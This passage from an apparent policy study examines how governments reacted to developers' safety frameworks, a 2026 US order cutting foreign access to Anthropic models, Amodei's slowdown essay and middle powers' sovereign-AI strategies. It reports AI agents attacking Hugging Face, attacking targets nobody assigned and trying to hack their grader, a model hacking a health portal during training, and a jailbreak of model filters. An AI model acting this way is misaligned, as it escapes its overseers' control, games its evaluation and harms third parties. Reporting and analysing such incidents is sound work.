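Developers' frameworks can plausibly spread to other countries, because a company can adopt one without a parliament, a treaty or a translation into legal language. Naver published its framework four weeks after the Seoul summit, while South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force more than a year after the National Assembly passed it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the American policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) expects the practices of leading AI companies to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. However, he writes mainly about the United States and does not trace the spread of any practice from one country to another.

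The record abroad is less impressive. A year and a half after Seoul, two-thirds of the foreign signatories had published no general framework. The rest published theirs after the British and South Korean governments had collected the promises and set a date, so the process was not purely private. Without the summits, there might have been even fewer foreign frameworks.

State rules also spread to other countries, sometimes after being revoked at home. President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order on AI in January 2025, but its threshold of 10^26 operations reappears in the decree that puts South Korea's AI Basic Act into effect. The decree applies it to any company that trains a large enough model for the Korean market, including companies that made no voluntary commitments. Naver rewrote its own framework to fit the state's rule.

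Private rules seem to spread across borders faster than laws, but more of their content is lost. They are also easier to drop. A company can copy only the parts that suit it, and nobody can challenge the omissions in court. Naver, for example, left out any condition for halting development.

### Why some companies took the frameworks up

A company may adopt a framework because it believes in it, because customers or regulators expect it, because everyone else has one, or because it wants to join a group that others control. These motives can produce identical documents, but other evidence may distinguish one motive from another.

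An adopter most plausibly believes in a framework when it does more than it has to. Shanghai AI Laboratory had made no promise in Seoul, yet it added early-warning lines, tested many models and published the results. This is not conclusive evidence of belief, because a research institute also gains prestige from such work. But the work would be harder to explain if the laboratory thought the thresholds were only a way to protect American companies.

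Imitation is the explanation that best fits Naver's first framework. The company kept DeepMind's numbers but changed what they measured, which is more common when people copy a rule than when they have worked through its reasons. Market pressure probably contributed too. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* presented the document as a way to win customers abroad. The European Union's code of practice, which now calls for a framework from developers of the largest models, can't have compelled Naver or G42 because it came into use only in August 2025, though they may have expected something like it.

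G42 had the strongest reason to seek admission. It depended on American chips and had accepted a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in April 2024, after agreeing to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reported the launch in the week before the Paris summit. G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* credits METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit, with helping to develop it. METR had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and publishes templates for companies that have not reached the frontier. Working with these groups may also have persuaded some of G42's staff that the framework was worthwhile.

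Two organisations in the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. G42 did so, but the institute had published nothing by December 2025. Both are close to the government, so a general Emirati belief in safety frameworks doesn't explain the difference, though G42's greater need for American partners might. A framework built around guarding weights may also have made little sense for the institute, which had said in Seoul that it was committed to releasing its language models openly. However, Meta wrote a framework while it was also releasing its models' weights.

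Anthropic's retreat from its unconditional pledge to pause allows a better test of why G42 has a similar duty in its own framework. If G42 keeps that duty, it more likely believes in it than merely copied it. But G42 might also keep it out of inertia, which would look the same as belief at least until G42 trains a model capable enough for the clause to constrain it.

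## How governments reacted to the access cut-off and the slowdown call of 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic disagreed with the order but switched off both models for all customers within hours. Three months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole AI industry to slow down, and President Trump dismissed the idea. Because Anthropic and the US government disagreed both times, foreign governments' reactions help to distinguish their views of Washington from their views of the companies.

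### Mythos Preview and the order of 12 June

Anthropic had already restricted a model on its own initiative that spring. In April it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at cybersecurity drew attention from Wall Street and government officials. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that the company did not intend to make the model generally available and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. A release like this gives those organisations time to repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool, but banks and ministries outside the group do not get that time.

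Anthropic thought its safeguards were good enough for a public release by June, and on 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 with filters meant to block dangerous answers. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a well-known figure claimed on X the next day to have defeated the filters. On 12 June, the company received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, for any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, which a US official confirmed.

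Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it serves customers through a shared cloud system, where it could not easily separate Americans from foreigners. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. By several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than chips or other hardware. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it an escalation and advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If they build such checks, a future order could cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access.

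The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic saw had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a much more serious kind that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

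Anthropic admitted that it probably could not make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Instead, it relied on making jailbreaks narrow or expensive, on monitoring, and on keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attacks. The company argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from the company selling the models, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share.

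The company also objected to the procedure. Earlier that month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for tougher regulation of frontier AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the American aviation regulator can ground aircraft. After the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should have such a power, but under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

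Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. Eighteen days later, the United States was still working through approvals and wanted restrictions in place before wide distribution, according to Indian government sources in ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, spoke of releasing models gradually to trusted partners. Access for customers abroad was therefore coming to depend partly on which countries the US government trusted.

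### A jailbreak and a nationality rule

The wording of the order fits the instrument reading better than the universal one, because it took the models only from foreigners. On the universal reading, the government should withhold a model from everyone if it is unsafe no matter who uses it. If the danger was a jailbreak, nationality is an odd criterion for cutting off access, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak, while a hospital in Nairobi would lose the model for every purpose.

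However, the wording may have more to do with the law available to officials. Export controls govern the transfer of technology to foreigners, and American rules can treat showing it to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The United States had no federal statute of the kind Anthropic wanted, so an official who wished to stop a model quickly may have had few other legal options. The order also made no exception for allies. A government using AI access to reward allies would probably have made one, as the Commerce Department did in January 2025 when it sorted countries into tiers for chips.

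The order is weak evidence about American motives but good evidence of other governments' dependence on the United States. Those that had planned around an American model now knew that Washington could cut off access to it on a Friday evening, and that the developer's disagreement would not delay this.

### India asks for a promise

India had a lot to lose because it is Anthropic's second-largest market. Tata Consultancy Services, one of the country's biggest technology companies, has a partnership with Anthropic under which 50,000 of its employees are to get Claude. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) described the public debate two days after the order. The debate included a proposal for a fund of ₹500 billion a year (about $5 billion) and calls to embrace open-source models, including Chinese ones.

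In 2024, the government had approved about ₹104 billion for its whole IndiaAI Mission, to spend over five years. The fund would have spent nearly five times that amount every year, but it was a proposal in a debate, and the government had not adopted it.

The interest in Chinese models is awkward for Washington because an order meant to protect American security made a rival's products look more dependable to some people in a friendly country. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it regardless of what the US Commerce Department or Beijing decides.

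Indian officials reacted more mildly than the commentators. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, raised the matter in Washington in late June, on the sidelines of a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," he said. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that India wanted to build models such as Claude into its digital infrastructure, including healthcare and agriculture services, and needed reliable access to do so.

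Krishnan told Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, that US officials had mentioned that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance." This is his own, cautiously worded account of a conversation. As he describes it, the assurance covers only technology that India already has. Krishnan also said that the Americans were considering a review of models before release, so the US could honour that assurance and still withhold the next model from the start.

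He did not dispute the American reason for the order, which he described to the reporter as a concern about how people might use the models. He treated the cut-off mainly as a supply problem, and of the three kinds of parity, he was pressing for parity in access. ANI also reports that India wants to diversify its supply chains and build its own models. This fits the same approach, since a country that doubts a supplier can ask for guarantees and look for alternatives without accusing it of bad faith.

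### Britain, the European Union and other partners

Britain's position was odder than India's because its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the order covered British nationals like everyone else. Early access for testing evidently does not protect a country's companies from losing access to the finished product. The order doesn't seem to have damaged the institute's relationship with the United States much, since Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, still told the Security Council in September how closely the two worked together.

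The European Union has more influence over AI rules than almost any other body outside the United States and China. Its AI Act governs what companies may sell in Europe, so it can keep a model off the market, but it does not oblige an American company to supply one. The order showed that an equal role in rule-making did not protect Europeans from losing equal access.

The Gulf states already depended on the United States for chips, and the order extended that dependence to models. After June, an Emirati company had to consider that Washington might withdraw models as well as chips.

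### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that, since the summer, AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had assigned to them and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

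He was not asking companies to stop training. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argued, an extra year or two would let them learn from systems that really do deceive and cheat. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products.
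2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its competitors did. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. This access would partly address the complaint that outsiders see only redacted reports, but a foreign ministry would still have to trust evaluators it had not chosen.

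The third step has four levels, starting with the narrowest: a ban on AI help with biological weapons, tests of powerful models before release, a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors, and a full pause. Amodei thought a full pause unlikely because nobody could easily verify it.

He was much less conciliatory towards China. He did not want American companies to slow down while Chinese laboratories went ahead. He supported limiting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and acting against smuggling. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in overseas data centres and from unauthorised distillation, or training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. He argued that a wider American lead over the next three to five years could leave more room to negotiate limits later.

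The rule on overseas data centres would affect countries besides China. Chinese companies rent some data centres in Southeast Asia, and the owners would lose customers under a rule that their governments had no part in writing.

Anthropic has also published its own case for keeping America ahead of China. The company calls the chip controls "incredibly successful" and says that Chinese laboratories have come close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation. So although Anthropic protested against the June order, it supports export controls on chips to China. Officials in Beijing can read in the company's own words that it wants to preserve an American lead. However, this policy position does not show that Anthropic drew up its test for biological weapons for the same purpose.

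### "Fear-mongering" and the Global Times

China's government responded two days after the essay, when a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. According to the Global Times, Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts towards sound global governance, and called for open and inclusive development of AI.

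Guo was answering a question about China as a threat and did not comment on outside evaluators or slower training, so his remark was narrower than the headline word suggests. Ten days later, Xi Jinping told Trump that their two countries must keep AI under human control. The Chinese government therefore rejected the claim that a Chinese lead was dangerous but accepted that AI itself could be, so it would be a mistake to code Guo's reply as "China denies AI risk".

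The state-run Global Times went much further. Its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) claimed that the calls had an "ulterior motive" of maintaining market dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the executives wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for other companies. This is close to a pure form of the instrument reading, and the article supports it with three arguments, about timing, conduct and cost.

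Amodei published his essay the day after reports that Anthropic planned a public share offering that could raise $100 billion. Zhang suggested that a slowdown could let the company present weaker growth as responsibility. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with a sincere warning, because a company about to sell shares takes a risk when its chief executive says that products like its own may soon be able to take over the internet.

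The argument based on Anthropic's conduct is harder to dismiss. The newspaper lists the company's contracts for computing power, including $35 billion with one supplier, $45 billion with another and more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon's cloud business. It also cites the Wall Street Journal's observation that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. Anthropic needs computing power to serve customers as well as to train models, so the contracts do not prove that it was racing. The criticism was still fair in mid-September, though Anthropic's later decision to postpone training its next models weakens it somewhat.

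Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, argued, much as Gupta and Reddie do, that smaller companies and latecomers would struggle to pay for audits and extra tests. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 partly addresses this concern. The Decoder reports that its rules would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and also either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An Indian start-up would be exempt, but a successful challenger would eventually lose the exemption. Liu's point is therefore weak for companies far behind the frontier and stronger for those close to it, as one would expect from the ladder argument.

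The Global Times has an interest in promoting China's AI models. Its article praises the country's open models, which it says accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, and contrasts them with American barriers. The interviews are useful evidence of which arguments Chinese state media want to spread, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese officials privately believe.

Some Americans were suspicious too. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that serve itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and doubted that the industry should police itself. Distrust of Amodei's motives is therefore not in itself evidence of a foreign or developing-country view. These critics also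 want different things. Karpf thinks regulation can change companies' incentives, while the Global Times wants fewer obstacles for Chinese companies.

### India sees no reason to pause

On 21 September, unnamed sources at India's IT ministry told the Press Trust of India that the country had no reason to slow its AI research. "We are not at the frontier end of it," they said, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). India aimed to build applications and models for its own people.

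The sources were asked whether India might slow down, which Amodei had not asked it to do, so their reply neither supports nor rejects a slowdown in California. They also said they were concerned about safety. Existing law already required reports of incidents in which an AI agent went beyond its task, and the ministry was tightening the deadlines and the required content. Four days earlier the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said that the risks to users made AI regulation necessary. India's government thus responded to the incidents at the frontier with a stricter reporting rule, a modest form of agreement with those who had warned of the risks.

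Indian analysts supplied more of the reasoning. CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* quotes Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, a research institute, who said the debate over slowing down had largely taken shape among the countries and companies that build the most powerful models. It also quotes Ravi Venkatesan, who founded another institute and said that for most Indian workers "the risk is too little diffusion, not too much". He argued that if India held back, foreign companies would keep selling AI to Indian customers and only Indian firms would fall behind. Achyuta Ghosh, a technology analyst, added that the foreign clients of India's IT companies already expected faster work for less money and could take their business elsewhere. Losing that business would be serious for an industry that earned about $315 billion in the 2026 financial year.

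These are good arguments against slowing the use of AI in India, but they are irrelevant to whether Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down. Kumari makes this distinction clearly in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*, and adds that a pause at home could delay abilities that India is only starting to develop. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an advisory firm, did want India to slow some uses where mistakes can do permanent harm, such as hiring, credit, welfare and workplace surveillance. He would slow the deployment of AI systems, whereas Amodei would slow their development.

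The ministry's reason is also limited, because a country outside the frontier need not pause its own research but can still be harmed by someone else's. CNA mentions that an experimental OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health portal during its training. Neither Australia nor India has a frontier company, and India has far more people whose health records an agent could reach. One would therefore expect New Delhi to favour a slowdown elsewhere, as long as it kept its access to existing models.

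Ministers from Africa, the Caribbean and the Gulf also spoke about AI that autumn, but their speeches do not count as responses to Amodei. Even Liberia, which warned the Security Council against delay, was asking governments to move faster. That is compatible with asking companies to slow down but does not imply it.

### Who would gain from a slower frontier

A slowdown that applied only to the leaders would help everyone else to catch up. Take again a latecomer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power, where both grow fivefold a year. If the leader slows to threefold and the latecomer does not, the gap shrinks by a factor of 5/3 each year and closes after

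log 100 / log (5/3) ≈ 9 years.

Few countries could afford to grow fivefold for nine years. Latecomers also learn from published methods and open models, so a slower frontier would give them less to copy. Still, a rule that slows only the leaders helps latecomers catch up.

Chip controls can make the country they target fall further behind even when the leader slows down. If the controls cut that country's growth to twofold a year while the leader grows threefold, the leader's advantage grows by a factor of 1.5 each year. These rates are illustrative, but they show why Beijing and New Delhi would see Amodei's proposal so differently. China would face both the invitation to slow down and the controls, while India, as a member of Pax Silica, might face neither.

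The two governments' reactions match this difference in their interests quite closely. China objected, and India said the matter did not concern its own research. This fits the ladder argument, but two countries are a small sample, and Amodei had named China, but not India, as a danger. Any government would probably have objected to being named, whatever its position in AI.

### The US–China dialogue seen from New Delhi

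The New Indian Express opinion column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out the same tension in Amodei's essay, in which he asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The column uses a mathematical model of a two-player race, published by KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. The model's outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize.

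The model has four possible outcomes: both players pause, both race, both would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the column, Amodei assumes the last outcome and wants to prevent it with export controls. But in the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and having fewer chips does not change its view. If this is right, telling Beijing about accidents would do more for safety than cutting off its chips, yet according to the column, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data.

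The columnist also doubted that anyone could enforce a speed limit on self-improvement. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other states could detect them from a distance, but not underground. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could see the difference, but China and the United States would each have to believe evaluators in the other country.

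On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, even though Trump had called fears about AI a hoax less than two weeks earlier. The Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). In November, Amodei applauded the incident channel and restated his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

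By the Indian columnist's reasoning, the incident channel is the more promising half of American policy because it could raise each side's estimate of how much harm an accident would do. But the race in the model has only two players, and India is not one of them. If an agent escaped from an American or Chinese laboratory and reached an Indian bank, a channel between the United States and China would not entitle India to a warning. India would benefit from fewer accidents, but it would still depend on what the other two countries chose to share.

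India also has a strategic reason to watch the dialogue warily, though this is an inference from its position, not a statement by its officials. Washington values India partly as a counterweight to China, and Krishnan obtained his assurance at a meeting of a group designed to build supply chains without China. If the United States and China began to manage AI between themselves, India might find such assurances harder to get.

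### Positions before and after

Official statements from before and after the two events suggest that governments mostly kept the views they already had.

| Who and on what | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| India's government on access | February 2026: widen access to AI through voluntary programmes | June 2026: no abrupt cut-offs |
| India's government on restraint | November 2025: "innovation over restraint" | September 2026: no reason to pause, but stricter incident reports |
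| China's government on the American lead | July 2025: warning of an AI "monopoly" | September 2026: charge of "fear-mongering" and confrontation |
| Anthropic on a government's power to block models | Early June 2026: an agency should have it | After 12 June 2026: yes, under a fair statutory process |

The June order did not cause India's reluctance to slow down, which was already evident in guidelines the IT ministry released seven months earlier. China, too, had been complaining about American dominance for years before the order. The order did make India's request more specific, since wider access is worth less to a country if a foreign department can end it in an evening.

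The order may still have affected how officials read the companies' own rules, even if such statements would not show it. Anthropic's framework allows exemptions for vetted users, Project Glasswing gave a powerful model to selected organisations, and Helberg spoke of trusted partners. To an official in Jakarta or Brasília, these may sound like one policy, although a company chose the users in the first two cases and the US government would choose them in the third. Anthropic's public protest is a reason to distinguish the company's policies from the government's. But the company obeyed the order the same evening, and that may matter more to an official deciding whether to rely on its models.

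## How states seeking parity respond, country by country

A government that no longer trusts its access to foreign models can build its own, commit to one supplier country, pool its money with neighbours or spread its purchases over several suppliers. Its choice may also affect which safety rules it accepts, since a supplier can attach conditions. Four recent studies compare how states deal with this dependence. They focus mainly on influence and control, so they cover chips more than capability thresholds.

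### Four studies and their labels

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, compares South Korea, Singapore and India, three states with strong technology and a lot to lose from the rivalry between the United States and China. Tran's argument starts from the premise that nobody can fully explain how a large AI model arrives at an answer, so regulators fall back on audits, certificates and documentation. Washington and Beijing cannot easily check each other's claims about AI, and Tran argues that a capable third state with trusted procedures can gain influence by mediating between them.

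Tran uses process tracing, which follows each country's decisions over time, and finds that each seeks influence in a different way. South Korea delays and hedges, putting off commitments it could not reverse. Singapore aligns selectively, working with different powers on different tasks. India practises "normative intermediation", changing what a negotiation is about. As host of the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from precaution and security towards development.

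Tran examines only one country for each route, and no capable state that tried to mediate and failed, so the study cannot show how often these routes work. It also gives no example of the United States or China accepting an Indian or Singaporean audit of the other's frontier models. Tran acknowledges leaving out Brazil and the UAE and does not claim that the three governments planned their strategies.

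*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, covers far more countries. Cai and Guan rate each country's capability as low, medium or medium-high, using data on infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions. They then use the country's strategies, budgets and partnerships to judge whether it puts development, compliance, sovereignty or regional cooperation first, and check the two ratings against each other. They class India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia as sovereignty-minded and most African states as development-first. Southeast Asian states use non-binding rules to keep a balance between foreign models of regulation, and small island states mostly adopt templates from outside.

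Cai and Guan treat capability as the main explanation for what a state chooses, but their own figures fit this only loosely. They put Thailand and Malaysia in a medium-capability group, and Egypt, South Africa and Mexico in a medium-high one. Yet in the index of government AI readiness that they use, Thailand and Malaysia rank 34th and 38th, while the other three rank 52nd, 65th and 77th. Market size may justify some of these placements. National AI strategies also count towards the ratings for both capability and independence, so writing an ambitious strategy can make a government look stronger on both.

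Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is more a guide for policymakers than a test of a theory. It selects countries that had a national AI plan and differed in how they invest in and use AI. It also draws on anonymous interviews with people who build sovereign AI, and on workshops with participants from Europe and Southeast Asia, so its advice probably suits those regions best.

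Chatham House describes four strategies, each with a cost:

| Strategy | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specialize in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, home of the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | A foreign buyer may take over the key company, as Google did with Britain's DeepMind |
| Align with one superpower | UAE | The superpower's priorities may change |
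| Share with other middle powers | European Union | Members must trust one another and keep discipline |
| Hedge between suppliers | Japan, Singapore | It takes expert staff and may make every supplier suspicious |

*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, compares India and the UAE because they have so little in common. India is a lower-middle-income democracy of 1.4 billion people, while the UAE is a small and very rich monarchy. Neither has become self-sufficient in AI, despite India's huge pool of talent and the UAE's money, so few other middle powers can expect to do better. Joshi recommends "managed interdependence", in which a state builds some capabilities at home and finds partners for the rest.

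The studies often label the same state differently. Chatham House calls the UAE aligned, whereas Cai and Guan place it among the states that want to write their own rules. Chatham House says Singapore hedges, while Tran says it aligns selectively. The two labels for Singapore describe much the same behaviour, but those for the UAE differ because Cai and Guan give weight to what a government says it wants, while Chatham House looks at who supplies the chips.

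### What a state can hope to control

Many states can run AI models on computers they own, but almost none can train frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that keeping up with the frontier becomes 2 to 3.5 times as expensive every year. If a state could barely afford a frontier training run today and kept its budget constant, three years later it could pay for only an eighth of one (1/2³) at the slower rate and about a forty-third (1/3.5³) at the faster rate.

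Open-weight models offer a partial way around this. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A ministry could usefully test its own defences with such a model, and nobody else could switch it off, but an attacker with a better model might still find more weaknesses.

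Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this option is more exposed to politics than people assume, so they recommend combining it with negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing and ordinary cyber security. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, which a state can fix without a frontier model.

### India

India mainly seeks parity in access, along with enough capability to serve its own languages. By early 2026 the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main programme, had 38,000 GPUs (the processors that train and run AI models). American firms had supplied all of them, according to Joshi. The mission's budget is about $1.25 billion over five years, or about $250 million a year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts more than $700 billion in capital investment by five American companies in 2026, about 2,800 times the mission's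 annual budget, though not all of it is for AI.

India has put much of its effort into models such as Sarvam, which is meant to support 22 Indian languages. Rural patients can already use it to get medical advice and book appointments through WhatsApp. That is a sensible use of a small budget, because foreign developers have less reason to serve those patients well.

India also looks for partners other than the United States, though it usually still depends on American hardware. In February 2026 the Emirati company G42 agreed to set up an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India, with Emirati money and American chips. The data will stay in India under Indian rules. At full speed, 8 × 10^18 operations a second, the machine would take about 145 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold used in California's law. Training runs leave much of a machine's capacity unused, so a year is more realistic.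 India could then train a model above the threshold, but only by giving the whole machine to one project.

American companies can outspend the Indian government in India. Google has promised $15 billion over five years for its America-India Connect Initiative, twelve times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. ORF America's *How the United States and India Can Overcome the Sovereign Compute Trap* describes a direct tension between American exports of chips, cloud services and cables as a single package and India's wish for its own infrastructure.

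India prefers voluntary guidelines to a new AI law, which suits a country that adapts and deploys models more than it builds the most powerful ones.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE wants access too, and has far more money to obtain it. Joshi cites reports that it has spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, over a hundred times the IndiaAI Mission's total budget. The figure is unofficial and includes investments in foreign companies.

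The UAE at first worked with both American and Chinese companies. In 2023 the Biden administration restricted exports to the UAE because of its close ties to Chinese technology firms. The UAE then reduced its use of Chinese technology, though it kept several Chinese partners, and brought its national security standards closer to America's. In Joshi's account, it exchanged some reliance on Beijing for more reliance on Washington.

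Emirati investments in American firms and the American supercomputers on Emirati soil give the UAE some protection against a cut-off, which would now hurt American companies as well. Chatham House calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state". That may be right, but it describes the relationship at a time when both sides are satisfied with it.

A government cloud described as "sovereign" can still depend on a foreign company. According to *Sovereign AI* (2025), the UAE plans to run its government on a sovereign cloud built with Microsoft and Core42. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities order companies based in the United States to hand over data they store abroad, and Chatham House finds growing concern about this even among US allies. How much Emirati data the law could reach would depend on what Microsoft holds.

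The UAE's acceptance of American security conditions and G42's adoption of a safety framework fit the early stage of hegemonic socialization, which relies on rewards and pressure. They do not show whether Emirati officials would keep those rules if the UAE got its chips elsewhere.

### Brazil

Brazil puts more emphasis on parity in rule-making. Its AI plan for 2024 to 2028 commits about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) to public services, inclusion, high-performance computing and other areas. That is about three times the budget of India's programme, for a population less than a sixth of India's. But Cai and Guan judge Brazil's computing base weaker than those of the major powers, and the country still needs foreign chips and models.

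Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that combines rights protections with support for innovation, and the bill went to the lower house in March 2025. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that Brazil is legislating ahead of several G7 members. Brazil also used its 2024 G20 presidency to link AI governance to sustainable development and the regulation of online platforms.

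Brazil wants legally binding rules and wants to write them itself, so it is a poor example of a developing country that sees regulation as a trap set by rich countries.

### South Korea

Of the five states, South Korea comes closest to parity in capability. Its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, based on a list from the research group Epoch AI. Brookings judges the Korean models weaker than the best American and Chinese systems. South Korea also makes more than 60 percent of the world's memory chips, and its AI strategy includes a growth fund of 100 trillion won (roughly $70 billion), not all of it for AI.

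South Korea depends on both the United States and China. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, while Samsung and SK Hynix rely on American equipment in their Chinese factories. When the United States tightened its export controls in 2022 and 2023, South Korea obtained waivers for those factories. Tran sees this as successful hedging because it gave South Korea time and kept its options open. A less flattering interpretation is that South Korea asked for a favour that the United States could withdraw, and in mid-2025 American officials signalled that they might.

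Hedging may also become harder. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft US State Department letter warning that members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Brookings thinks the immediate target is China's new AI organization, but notes that the wording could also cover a purely Japanese, Korean and European project.

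South Korea also has historical reasons for wanting its own models. OpenAI's GPT-4 described Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed territory. The South Korean government denies that any dispute exists, and many Koreans connect Japan's claim with its colonial rule over their country. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that the answer prompted efforts to build models that reflect the Korean account. The same paper mentions a South Korean investigation into DeepSeek for sending users' data abroad, so the suspicion extends beyond American companies.

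Even so, South Korea remains open to safety rules. It has a binding AI law with duties for high-impact systems, and it helped obtain the companies' promises at the Seoul summit.

### Kenya

Kenya has much less to bargain with than India. Cai and Guan report that about 35 percent of Kenyans use the internet and that the country has around 19 data centres, compared with India's 296. Its strengths are M-Pesa, a widely used mobile payment system, and comparatively adaptable institutions. The national AI strategy of March 2025 builds on the country's digital economy. Ghana's plan to put $250 million into a national AI centre gives a sense of the sums involved in the region.

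Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped. Kenya's proposals contrast with the view of Cai and Guan, who class it as a state that puts development first and say that such states resist costly compliance rules and a narrow focus on frontier safety.

Both descriptions may be accurate. Almost all providers of powerful models are foreign, so strict duties would protect Kenyans at little direct cost to Kenyan firms. The risk is that a company decides the Kenyan market is not worth the trouble of complying. A draft also imposes no costs until parliament passes it and someone enforces it.

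### What might explain the differences

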